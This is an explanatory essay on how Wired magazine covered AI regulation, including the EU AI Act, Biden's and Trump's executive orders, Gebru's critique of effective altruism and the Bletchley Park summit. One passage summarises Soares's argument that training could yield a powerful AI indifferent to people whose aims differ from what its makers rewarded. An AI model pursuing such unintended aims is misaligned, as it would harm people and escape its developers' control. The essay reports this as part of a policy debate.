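# Wired's coverage of AI regulation, from the EU AI Act to SB 1047 and after

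## Wired and the groups that argue over AI regulation

Wired is an American magazine about technology and its effects on business, culture and politics. Louis Rossetto and Jane Metcalfe launched it in San Francisco in January 1993, and Condé Nast has owned it since 1998. Its reporters were covering governments' attempts to regulate artificial intelligence before ChatGPT made the subject popular. Two of the best-known attempts are the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, and SB 1047, a California bill on the most capable models. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. People who fear a catastrophe from AI and people who want it built faster disagree over such laws, and a third group is more concerned about the harm AI already does.

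### From the digital revolution to a politics desk

The early Wired distrusted regulators and would probably not have welcomed an AI Act. As a Columbia student in 1971, Rossetto had co-written a New York Times Magazine article on the young libertarian movement, and Wired shared that movement's outlook. The media scholar Dave Karpf, who has spent years reading Wired's back issues, says that under Rossetto the magazine treated business moguls as good and government bureaucrats as bad. In August 1995 it put Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, on its cover (Schneider 2025, *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology Is Alive and Well*). That same month two British media scholars, Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, published the essay "The Californian Ideology", in which they accused Wired of repeating Gingrich's views uncritically and ignoring his plans to cut welfare.

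Accounts differ on when the outlook changed. In Battelle Media's *Wired's Backbone Stiffens* (2025), John Battelle, the founding managing editor, complains of a long drift into gadgets, lifestyle and flattering pieces about the industry. He credits Katie Drummond, who became global editorial director in 2023, with bringing back some of the original rebel voice. Karpf dates the change earlier, saying that the boosterism lasted through Chris Anderson's editorship, which ended in 2012, and that the magazine turned confrontational under Nick Thompson between 2017 and 2020. The earlier date fits the AI coverage better, since some of Wired's sharpest pieces on the industry came out before Drummond arrived.

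Drummond did add a politics desk. According to an Associated Press account in Newsday (2025), she hired three reporters and two editors ahead of the 2024 presidential election, expecting technology to flood the campaign with disinformation. Disinformation mattered less than she had feared, and the team turned to the growing ties between Donald Trump's campaign and Silicon Valley executives. It then covered Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting project whose young staff Wired identified. The magazine gained 62,500 American subscribers in the first two weeks of February 2025. Drummond explained in WNYC Studios' *How Big Tech Sets the Agenda in Trump's America* that business and politics reporters worked on the DOGE stories together, which is why many of them carry several bylines. AI lobbying is also a subject for both business and politics reporters.

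### Who writes, and in what form

Will Knight, a senior writer, had covered AI for about a decade by 2023, when Carnegie Council published *Tales from the Hype Beat*, an interview about AI hype and how far anyone can govern the technology. Steven Levy, who has been with the magazine far longer than most of its staff, writes profiles and columns. Khari Johnson and Morgan Meaker reported on AI policy in the years around the AI Act, and Maxwell Zeff later covered lobbying over state bills, including one in Illinois.

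Wired's staff write news reports and columns. In a news report, the writer mostly attributes opinions to other people, although a headline or an unattributed phrase can also express a judgment. A column openly gives the columnist's view. Wired also prints opinion essays by outsiders, which are easy to misread as the magazine's own position once they circulate online under its name. An outside essay is evidence that an editor found the argument worth printing, but it is poor evidence of what Wired's own staff think.

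### What the three groups want

Safety advocates want rules chiefly to prevent catastrophic harm from very capable AI. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave a stark version of this fear on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He argues that a powerful AI need not hate people to kill them. If it cares nothing for them and uses the world's resources for its own ends, they die as a side effect. He is not reassured that today's chatbots are mostly helpful, and the book explains why by comparing AI training to human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread human genes, yet humans ended up wanting many other things, and training might likewise produce an AI whose aims differ from the behaviour its makers rewarded. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and judged that its case depends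 on matters nobody has settled. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt work on very capable AI altogether, but most of the bills that safety advocates have backed ask for much less, such as published safety plans, tests for dangerous abilities and reports of serious incidents.

Present-harms critics are researchers and rights groups concerned with discrimination, surveillance and other damage that AI already causes. They tend to want duties attached to particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing, and limits on the data companies may take. The best known is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who worked on AI ethics at Google. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), a long staff feature, covers her departure and the question of whether a large technology company can take criticism from its own employees.

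Accelerationists want AI developed faster and regard most AI-specific regulation as harmful. They argue partly from national rivalry. The introduction to R Street Institute's *My chat with tech policy analyst Adam Thierer on regulating AI*, a podcast episode with a senior fellow at that free-market think tank, says that losing America's competitive edge is a far more real threat than the "supposed" existential risk. The other two groups have mostly appeared in Wired as rivals, even though they share an opponent in accelerationists, who can dislike a bias audit as much as a safety test.

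### Gebru against effective altruism

On 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, Gebru published the opinion essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) in Wired. Members of the effective altruism movement try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and many of them have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is one of the highest priorities. The movement was then in disgrace because one of its largest donors, Sam Bankman-Fried, had just seen his cryptocurrency exchange FTX go bankrupt.

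Gebru argues that the people who talked most about AI safety were financing the danger. A small set of billionaires, including Musk, Peter Thiel and Bankman-Fried, had paid for work on "beneficial" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-like breadth. This funding helped create OpenAI, which began in 2015 with $1 billion in pledges. Its language model GPT-3 then set off a race to build ever larger models, which spread hateful text and disinformation, dangers Gebru and her co-authors had warned about in a 2021 paper. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff as a safety company, had raised $704 million, most of it from donors in the movement. In her view, money was also buying influence over academic priorities. A safety workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, was advertising $100,000 in best-paper awards with sponsorship from Bankman-Fried's charity.

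She says almost nothing about regulation. She proposes a different kind of developer instead, such as Te Hiku Media, which built language tools to revive te reo Māori under a licence that gives Māori the first benefit from their own data.

The best reply to the Wired essay came from a commenter under a copy posted on a website for effective altruists. The commenter accepted Gebru's case about the harm AI does to marginalised communities but rejected the link from donors to research, arguing that rich people can invest in AI and fund safety work without the safety work serving their investments. The commenter thought effective altruists could best disprove the charge by working on the problems Gebru raised, including the carbon cost of training and the treatment of workers who label data. The person who posted the copy was less generous and wanted a database of "misinformation" about the movement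 in large news outlets. Another reader advised against the database, saying that answering bad-faith attacks wastes time.

One of Gebru's examples also weakens her case. She describes how OpenAI dropped its limits on sharing photorealistic faces after start-ups such as Stability AI mocked such measures as paternalistic. Those competitors scorned safety rules, so their influence is hard to blame on people who cared too much about safety. Her stronger point is that safety money helped found the laboratories that then raced each other, and the commenter's distinction between donors and research does not fully answer it.

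Some on the safety side wanted a truce with Gebru's camp. The post *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, on a forum for effective altruists, presents that camp as potential natural allies. It calls Gebru's dismissal from Google unfair and describes it as a warning about unaccountable power in a few firms. It also notes that she had recently dismissed effective altruism in public with an obscenity.

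### The "doom-obsessed" summit

Wired's staff came closer to taking a side in October 2023, about a week before Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. They headlined their report "Britain's Big AI Summit Is a Doom-Obsessed Mess", which was their own wording rather than a quotation from a source.

The reporting itself was mostly about the guest list. The British government had built the event around "frontier AI", which it defined as large multipurpose models that match or exceed the one behind ChatGPT. Wired, again in its own voice, called the concept "somewhat nebulous" and explained that it determined who was invited, because only a handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build such models. The magazine spoke to more than a dozen British AI experts and executives, and none had been invited. The only known attendee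 from the British AI industry was Google DeepMind, which is American-owned.

Wired's headline is easier to rebut than its reporting. Ciaran Martin, formerly head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, acknowledged in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the declaration signed by 28 governments was thin on detail, as was a further agreement between some Western governments and large American companies. He still thought the meeting had moved the world forward on AI safety. ITPro Today carried a report that Vice President Kamala Harris's office had helped to get civil society leaders invited, and that the AI researcher Deb Raji and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, were expected. So critics concerned with AI's present harms were not shut out. But Raji and Nelson both worked in the United States, so Wired's finding about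 British companies and researchers stands.

Both pieces treat the focus on catastrophe as a distortion, but the report does more than repeat Gebru's argument. Many of the people who complained to Wired about the summit were executives who wanted to take part in it.

### Counting the coverage

Two studies have tried to measure Wired's attitude to AI across thousands of articles, and neither found it hostile to the technology. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, collected 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021, 694 of them from Wired and the rest from Gizmodo, the Guardian and the New York Times. They used software to sort the articles by theme, search for four kinds of risk and score the tone, with higher scores meaning a more positive tone. Wired averaged 0.08, below Gizmodo (0.32) but above the Guardian (−0.02) and the Times (−0.15).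 The differences between outlets are small compared with the variation within each one.

The study's results on regulation combine all four outlets. Articles about governing AI rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. Of the 294 such articles in the sample, 69% mentioned bias or discrimination and 60% mentioned surveillance, so the press was discussing AI rules largely in the terms of the present-harms critics well before ChatGPT. The study did not measure how often the press discussed extinction, because its search list covered only four risks: data bias, surveillance, disinformation, and cyber-crime or cyber-war.

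A team at the Universitat Politècnica de València studied Wired alone in *Exploring the Relationship between the Coverage of AI in WIRED Magazine* (2024). They scored 4,265 articles that Wired had tagged "artificial intelligence" between January 2018 and April 2023, using two programs that add up the positive and negative words in a text. Most articles scored as positive, and both positive and negative language grew stronger over the five years. A quarter of the articles never used the term "AI" or "artificial intelligence", though most of those used narrower terms such as "machine learning". Word counts like these are a crude measure, because a cheerful gadget review raises the score while a sober report on a bill may barely change it. Both samples also end before Drummond took over.

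### What Silicon Valley says about Wired

The loudest complaints since then have come from technology investors and the political right. In February 2025 the conservative activist Charlie Kirk accused the magazine of exposing DOGE employees to harassment. Drummond replied that the coverage was "rigorously reported and fact-checked", according to Newsday. Musk called Wired a far-left propaganda mouthpiece.

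In early March 2026 Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the weapons company Anduril, wrote a series of posts on X likening Wired to a gossip site and proposing to buy it. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up funder Y Combinator, supported him in *Trae Stephens Wants to Buy Wired. He’s Right*. Tan objected that Wired's 2025 list of the most dangerous people on the internet included Musk and President Trump but neither Xi Jinping nor Vladimir Putin, and that a job advertisement for a politics correspondent referred to "tech oligarchs". He also pointed out that Wired had published work under the name of a freelancer who turned out to be an AI-generated fake. Tan believes good technology journalism creates "the intellectual conditions for investment and progress".

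The quarrel hardly touches on AI regulation. Tan's closest reference to it is a reposted jibe at journalists for complaining that ChatGPT works less well in some languages than in others. The two reporters Stephens praises by name, Levy and Knight, both write about AI. The critics object to the politics desk and the people who direct it, so treating their complaints as an accelerationist verdict on how Wired covers AI laws would be a stretch.

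Drummond told the New York Times that anyone who still fails to see why Wired covers politics is "either willfully ignorant or a complete idiot", according to *How Drummond has remade Wired* (Roush, 2026). *No Fanboys Need Apply* (Greenwell, 2026) describes the staff's purpose as holding the most powerful companies and people to account, and cites a gain of more than 200,000 subscribers in a year. Karpf thinks the current magazine is the best Wired has ever been, but he agrees with Tan that it has left its techno-optimist roots behind.

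The camps are less distinct than their labels imply. Newcomer's *WIRED's Editor on Elon, Trump & Silicon Valley's War on the Press* (2026), an interview with Drummond, lists Thiel and Stephens among those who would like to buy or dismantle the magazine. Gebru's essay had named Thiel as one of the billionaires funding AI safety.

### The owner's deal with OpenAI

Wired's owner, Condé Nast, has formed a partnership with OpenAI, one of the companies Wired's reporters cover. OpenAI (2024) announced on 20 August 2024 that it would display material from Condé Nast's titles, including Wired, in ChatGPT and in SearchGPT, then a prototype search tool that linked to news stories. OpenAI gave no price and did not mention training its models on the articles. Condé Nast's chief executive, Roger Lynch, described the partnership as multi-year in a memo to staff, which TheWrap's *Condé Nast Partners With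 OpenAI to Let ChatGPT Surface Work* printed in full.

The deal gives Condé Nast a commercial interest in OpenAI's goodwill, and OpenAI lobbies on several of the laws that Wired covers. If that interest affected Wired's coverage, it would make it gentler, the opposite of what Tan and Stephens complain about. Even so, Wired's newsroom was the first to report the deal, according to TheWrap.

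## How Wired reported the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and more than 300 organisations sent it comments that summer. Wired reported on those comments, published an outside expert's essay on the draft in 2022, and covered the December 2023 agreement on the law's main terms. OpenAI was one of the organisations that sent comments, so it was lobbying on AI law well before it had a deal with Wired's owner.

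The Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans a few outright, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build databases. High-risk uses stay legal under strict conditions. A company whose software screens job applicants or helps decide welfare claims must assess whether it complies with the law and meet standards for data quality and transparency, as the Berkman Klein Center (2023) explains. Chatbots and deepfakes face lighter transparency duties, and spam filters face almost none. The final law also puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models, whatever customers do with them. All must meet transparency requirements and have a copyright policy. Those whose models took at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train must also assess and reduce "systemic risk". The Act gives little detail on how to do that, according to *EU Publishes General-Purpose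 AI Code of Practice* (2025), and in July 2025 the EU issued a voluntary code to fill the gap.

### Three hundred lobbyists

The 2021 draft had no such rules for general-purpose models, and the argument was mostly about which uses belonged in the high-risk category. *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (Johnson, 2021) opened with a coalition of evangelical churches from more than 30 countries lobbying for the label to cover any AI used to alter human beings.

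The draft defined high-risk AI as AI that can damage people's health or safety or infringe their fundamental rights. Johnson's own examples were false arrests, bad medical outcomes and mass surveillance, particularly of marginalised groups. He also cited two court rulings. In 2020 a Dutch court found that an algorithm for detecting benefit fraud violated human rights, and in January 2021 an Italian court found that the delivery company Deliveroo's algorithm discriminated against workers by marking them down as unreliable when they were ill or had an emergency. These are the concerns of present-harms critics. Johnson presented them as established facts and did not mention extinction.

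Johnson reported companies' objections at length and sometimes answered them. Equifax and Mastercard opposed a blanket high-risk label for AI that judges creditworthiness, saying it would raise costs and make assessments less accurate. Johnson replied in his own voice that numerous studies had found discrimination in algorithmic lending. He offered no comparable rebuttal when rights groups said the draft was too weak. Access Now, an international digital rights group, complained that the draft's bans were vague and full of loopholes, and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe wanted outside auditors to check every high-risk system.

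Johnson was more careful about costs. Commission staff expected the Act to cost the global AI industry between €1.6 billion and €3.3 billion a year by 2025. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, put the cost to European businesses alone above €10 billion, with bills of up to €400,000 for some smaller firms. Johnson told readers that the centre's parent organisation takes money from large technology companies, and that the US Chamber of Commerce had repeated its figures. He traced the gap between the estimates to the cost of setting up a quality management system, which can run to hundreds of thousands of euros. The centre's analyst, Ben Mueller, had included this cost, while Commission staff had left it out, saying that most companies making AI already have such a system. Johnson did not discuss whether that was less plausible for a new start-up than for a company like Siemens.

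His most farsighted passage was about general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-3. Google told the Commission that their creators would find it difficult or impossible to comply with the Act, and it wanted whoever modified a system to be liable for the modified version. Like Google, the Future of Life Institute thought the draft should deal with such models, but it feared that judging a system by a single use "could allow increasingly transformative technologies to evade regulatory scrutiny".

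When Wired quoted the institute on the Act in 2021, Johnson called it "a nonprofit research group". This is accurate but leaves out that its founders set it up largely to reduce catastrophic risks, including those from AI. The Berkman Klein Center says the gap in the draft became clear after the release of ChatGPT, but Wired's readers could have learned of it 14 months before that release.

### Bryson's two escape routes

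One of Johnson's main sources was Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, who had co-written a rebuttal of the Center for Data Innovation's figures. Six months later she made her own case in a guest essay for Wired, *Europe Is in Danger of Using the Wrong Definition of AI* (2022).

The Commission's draft defined AI broadly, as software that uses any of a list of techniques to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. About half the member states wanted to narrow this to systems capable of "learning, reasoning, or modeling". Bryson thought the change would give companies two ways around the law. A firm could switch to conventional software, with rules written by hand, and escape the Act however much damage those rules did. Or it could pick the most opaque system available, claim the prestige and investment that come with "real" AI, and rely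 on the opacity to make it hard to check what the system was doing.

Her example of the first danger was the British Post Office. Faulty accounting software from Fujitsu showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office believed the software over its branch managers. Some managers went to prison and others went bankrupt. The software was not intelligent in the sense the member states had in mind.

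Bryson argued that a broad definition would not burden harmless programs with paperwork, because the risk categories already prevent this. Under the original draft, video games and robot vacuum cleaners would face no new burden. She preferred to define intelligence as the capacity to act effectively as circumstances change, which covers both simple and complicated programs. Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*, a short notice from her university, wrongly says she also warned against too broad a definition. Her remark about companies settling for the "second-best system" is about what happens when the law stops counting some good systems as AI.

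She lost at least part of the argument. The final Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Post Office's accounting system would probably fall outside the Act.

Bryson named Google as one company that would welcome a narrower definition. She recalled a 2020 panel at which a member of Google's legal staff suggested regulating only AI based on a machine-learning algorithm less than 24 months old, then lowered the limit to 18 months. She worried that officials and companies would hide behind software that no one could hold to account, and Johnson had a similar concern. She did not mention catastrophe.

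### Thirty-six hours in Brussels

ChatGPT had been out for a year when negotiators from the Parliament, the Commission and the member states met to finish the law. Meaker (2023), in *The EU Just Passed Sweeping New Rules to Regulate AI*, reported their deal on 8 December, less than six weeks after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The talks had taken more than 36 hours between Wednesday afternoon and Friday evening.

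Meaker explained the dispute over foundation models clearly. One side saw companies such as OpenAI and Google as the source of potential problems and wanted rules for the models themselves. The other wanted rules only for the businesses that turn those models into products. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, argued for the second approach. He said governments ban malware but don't regulate the programming language C just because someone might write malware in it.

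Mensch's comparison is a good argument against treating a model as dangerous regardless of how anyone uses it. But a programmer has to write malware in C, whereas a language model may write it on request. A small firm building on someone else's model also cannot easily inspect or correct what that model learned in training, so rules aimed only at products would put the duty on the company least able to carry it out. Mensch's full statement, which Willison (2023) reproduced, ends by asserting that nothing in the models' behaviour justifies changing the regulatory framework. This was the point in dispute, and Meaker quoted nobody who answered him.

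Meaker also left out how powerful his allies were. Eleven days earlier, Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, had reported that Germany, France and Italy had thrown the negotiations into disarray by rejecting rules for foundation models. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, handled Mistral's lobbying, according to VentureBeat's *The EU AI Act passed, but Mistral parties on*. Meaker reported that European AI companies were worried about innovation, but didn't mention that the EU's three largest economies had taken the same side.

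Her coverage of police use of biometrics was better. She reported that the hardest argument of the final days was over whether police could use facial recognition and other biometrics to identify people in public. Daniel Leufer of Access Now told her that a live system can identify someone standing in a railway station now, while a retrospective one can search stored footage and work out that the same person went to a bank and a supermarket yesterday. He thought both destroyed anonymity in public. The negotiators allowed police to use such systems for certain crimes. Leufer was disappointed by the "loopholes", and Access Now had made the same complaint about the first draft.

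Apart from Mensch and Leufer, Meaker quoted only officials and legislators. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of the European Parliament, said the law would keep large models from posing systemic risks. Meaker quoted nobody from a safety group, although the rules for the most powerful models were the part of the deal most relevant to safety advocates' fears.

### One adjective

Meaker did describe those fears, in a single sentence. She wrote that ChatGPT's release had alarmed some AI experts, whose comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons she called "hyperbolic." She did not name the experts or say what was exaggerated.

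Meaker had some grounds for writing this. Nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities, and no AI system in 2023 had done anything similar. A reporter does not have to give every warning equal weight, and just before this sentence Meaker had described harm that was already happening, including a Dutch scandal in which families lost their children after decisions linked to algorithms.

But the best-known comparison of that year was more modest than "hyperbolic" suggests. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, among them Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's Sam Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They were ranking a possible future danger, not claiming that existing models were as destructive as bombs. They may have ranked it too high, but Meaker gave no argument that they had.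 The legislators she was writing about did not dismiss such dangers. The preamble to the final Act mentions chemical, biological and nuclear risks from the most capable models, and the possibility of losing control of them.

One adjective in a news report written on deadline is weak evidence of a magazine's views, but it appeared only six weeks after the "doom-obsessed" headline about the Bletchley Park summit. Meaker's report also included Mensch's and Leufer's arguments but none from the people worried about catastrophe, whom it described only with that adjective.

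### What "passed" meant, and when the rules apply

Wired's headline was premature. The negotiators had reached a political agreement, the more accurate term used in *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act* (Meyer, 2023), and Meaker opened the Wired article by describing an agreement on the details. VentureBeat made the same mistake in its headline. Parliament did not approve the law until March 2024, by 523 votes to 46, according to a news report quoted in Siegler's *Strangulation or Regulation?*. The member states adopted it on 21 May, and it entered into force on 1 August.

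Meaker wrote that the bans would take effect in six months, the transparency rules in twelve and the full law in about two years. These intervals matched the adopted Act, except that high-risk AI built into products had three years. But the periods began only in August 2024, so anyone counting from the date of her report would have expected the first bans in June 2024, eight months too early.

The EU has since changed the later dates. The Commission proposed amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. They took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new deadlines.

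| Rules | Date in the 2024 Act | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, including social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, welfare and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI for making child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images | Not in the Act | 2 December 2026 |

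*Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the amendments, calls it misleading to say simply that the EU delayed the Act, because the omnibus added two bans and rolled back nothing already in force. The point about the bans is fair, but the claim that nothing was rolled back is a little too generous. From February 2025, companies had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, and White & Case notes that they now need only take measures to support that understanding.

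The delay mainly affects the uses of AI that Wired had worried about most. Johnson wrote about welfare algorithms, credit scores and policing in 2021, and the high-risk rules for all three will now take effect more than six years after his article. The duties for general-purpose models, which were not in the first draft, have applied since August 2025.

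## How Wired reported federal AI policy under Biden and Trump

The United States has no general AI law like the AI Act. Presidents have made most federal AI policy through executive orders, which are instructions to government agencies that the next president can cancel. Joe Biden signed the most ambitious of these on 30 October 2023, and Donald Trump cancelled it on the day he returned to office. Between those dates, Wired reported on the order's main requirement for AI companies and predicted what would follow a Trump victory.

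### A Korean War law

The opening of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) warns of fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security. Most of these concerns are shared by critics who focus on AI's present harms. Taylor (2023) reported in *AI Executive Order Sets Foundation for Regulation, Research, and STEM Visa Reforms* that Biden used the order to tell agencies to develop safety standards and expand research on uses of AI, and to propose visa reforms to attract foreign specialists.

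The order also created a legal duty for developers of the largest models. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) explains that this duty rested on the 1950 Defense Production Act. That law is best known for letting the government put its own contracts ahead of a company's other customers when national defence requires it, but Biden used its power to demand information from industry. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its protections against theft and the results of its safety tests. That threshold is ten times the one at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and no publicly known model had reached it when Biden signed the order. Biden set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

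Will Knight reported for Wired in January 2024 that this requirement was about to take effect. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had discussed it at an event held by Stanford's Hoover Institution. SiliconANGLE's *Biden Administration to implement new AI regulations on tech companies* (2024) repeated Wired's report that the rule could begin within days, along with a separate proposal to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. It also said companies would have to safety-test every new AI system. That overstates the duty, because Biden's order required developers to hand over test results but not to pass a test or wait for permission to release a model. The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) more accurately describes a survey that asks companies about the testing they are doing.

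The White House said at the end of that month that it had started using the Act to compel reports. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

Republicans objected to the legal basis as well as the burden. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives in early 2024, Nancy Mace of South Carolina asked what test results had to do with defence production. She argued that the Defense Production Act gives presidents extraordinary powers in a war or emergency, but that the country was not at war and any AI emergency would be permanent, so the new powers had no natural end. She called the order "executive overreach" and cited a letter from the attorneys general of 20 states. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a brief from the free-market Mercatus Center, also discusses how a president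 could lawfully apply the Act to AI.

Mace had a point about the lack of an end date. But her objection is weaker against a demand for information than against an order to build something, because a government can hardly judge whether a technology matters to national defence without knowing what companies are making. No court settled the question before Trump cancelled the order.

### The "toothless" blueprint

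Wired had been more critical of Biden a year before the order. In October 2022 the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which sets out five principles for automated systems. The systems should be safe and effective, avoid discrimination and protect people's data. People should know when a system is making a decision about them, and should be able to opt out and deal with a human instead.

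Khari Johnson, who had covered the lobbying over the AI Act, called the blueprint "toothless against Big Tech", according to Common Dreams' *Biden Takes 'Important First Step' With AI Bill of Rights Blueprint* (2022). He explained that it was a nonbinding white paper, aimed mainly at the federal government, with no power over the large companies that shape the technology most. It would change how people used algorithms only if it influenced what agencies bought, or helped parents, workers and policymakers ask harder questions.

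Rights groups responded more favorably. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology and many other advocates called the blueprint an important step. ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union also praised it, but wanted the government to enforce its principles in policing and national security without exceptions.

Two days later, Mind Matters (2022), a news and commentary site, quoted a slightly softer passage from the Wired article and credited it to another writer, Jennifer Conrad. In that passage, the blueprint "could influence" what agencies acquire. The headline still called the blueprint toothless.

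Johnson was right about the blueprint's legal force, and it had some of the effects he thought it might. Biden's 2023 order cited the blueprint, and in March 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to test AI that affected people's rights before relying on it. Those instructions covered only the government's own use of AI, so private companies remained as free as Johnson had said they were.

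### Predictions before the election

Wired published Eric Geller's article "A Trump Win Could Unleash Dangerous AI" in October 2024. *Trump-seier kan slippe løs farlig kunstig intelligens* (2024), a brief in the Norwegian technology publication Digi.no, gives the article's main prediction, which is that Trump's opposition to "woke" safety standards would probably mean removing the regulations that protect Americans from misinformation, discrimination and other harms.

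After Trump won, Futurism summarised Wired's analysis and described two disputed parts of Biden's order. The first required companies to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or to break into it. Critics said this slowed development and forced companies to disclose trade secrets. The second instructed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, to produce guidance on matters including racial and gender bias in AI models. Trump's platform claimed that the order imposed "radical left-wing ideas" on the technology, and his supporters were referring to this second part.

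The article can therefore be read as making four predictions:

- Trump would cancel Biden's order.
- Developers would no longer have to report their safety tests.
- The government would stop working against bias and misinformation in AI.
- Americans would face more dangerous AI as a result.

Trump had already promised the first, and the second followed from it. The other two required more judgment.

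Geller's article covered conservative objections in enough detail for Futurism to relay them. The complaint about delay was the weaker one, because filing a report costs little compared with a training run of that size, and the order let a company release its model without waiting for a response. Companies had more reason to worry about trade secrets, since a government can leak test results even if it means to keep them confidential.

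Wired was less justified in calling all of this protective regulation. NIST's guidance was voluntary, so companies could ignore it just as they could ignore the blueprint, which Wired had called toothless for that reason. Only the reporting duty was binding, and it made companies inform officials about dangers without requiring anyone to fix them. Trump could remove a source of information and some expert advice, but little binding protection.

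### Which predictions held in 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, Trump revoked the order and dozens of Biden's others through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Its opening criticises diversity programmes and open borders and has little to do with computing. He formally confirmed the revocation to Congress in March, in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The reporting duty ended with the order, so Wired's first two predictions came true at once.

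Three days after the revocation, Trump signed his own order. Route Fifty's *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025) reported that the order gave officials 180 days to write an action plan for American "global AI dominance" and set up a process for undoing what agencies had done under Biden.

The third prediction could best be tested at NIST, which housed the AI Safety Institute that Biden's administration had created to test advanced models. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* reported that groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other companies wanted Congress to fund the institute and make it permanent. But Senator Ted Cruz, who was about to chair the committee that oversees NIST, was a prominent critic of Biden's order. In February, when observers expected deep cuts at the institute, Fortune (2025) pointed out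 that the cuts would seem inconsistent with the views of Trump's new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had praised NIST's work on AI at his confirmation hearing.

In March 2025 Knight reported direct evidence of the change: NIST had sent new instructions to the outside scientists it worked with. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, describes Wired's finding that NIST told these partners to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", and deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. The earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to look for discrimination in models' outputs.

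This is the best support for Geller's third prediction because it is based on a change in an official document rather than a guess about what Trump's appointees might do. A month later, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive against ideological bias was reaching government scientists and their partners.

Smith, who studies AI at Berkeley, objected that researchers measure unequal performance whatever their politics. She and her colleagues tested ChatGPT with ten varieties of English. For varieties other than standard American and British, its answers showed 9% lower comprehension and were 25% worse for demeaning content. A customer-service chatbot with that flaw would serve some people badly whether or not anyone called the problem ideological. Her argument is convincing on fairness, but it does not show that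 concern about political bias is unfounded. Researchers can also measure whether a chatbot favours one party, and a government could reasonably ask for both kinds of test. The March instructions added testing for political bias and removed the language about fairness.

In June 2025 the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The next month Trump published his action plan, which made more than 90 proposals. One was that NIST remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk. Trump also signed an order that day directing agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of ideological neutrality.

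But the plan kept some of the testing that safety advocates wanted, though not the work that present-harms critics valued. It gave the renamed centre the job of checking the most capable models for national-security risks, including whether they could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the day after the plan's release that once the agency had produced standards for measuring models, companies could "do all the evals that they ever imagined" (evals are tests of what a model can do).

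Wired's prediction about misinformation and discrimination was therefore mostly accurate for research and technical guidance, but less so for the government's own use of AI. When the budget office replaced Biden's instructions to agencies in April 2025, it still required them to test high-impact systems and consider their effects on civil rights.

### An order against state laws

In December 2025 Trump went beyond undoing Biden's work and turned to state AI laws. Many states had passed such laws while Congress had passed no general one, and Trump wanted a single national policy. According to Axios, he argued that companies could not build in America if they needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states".

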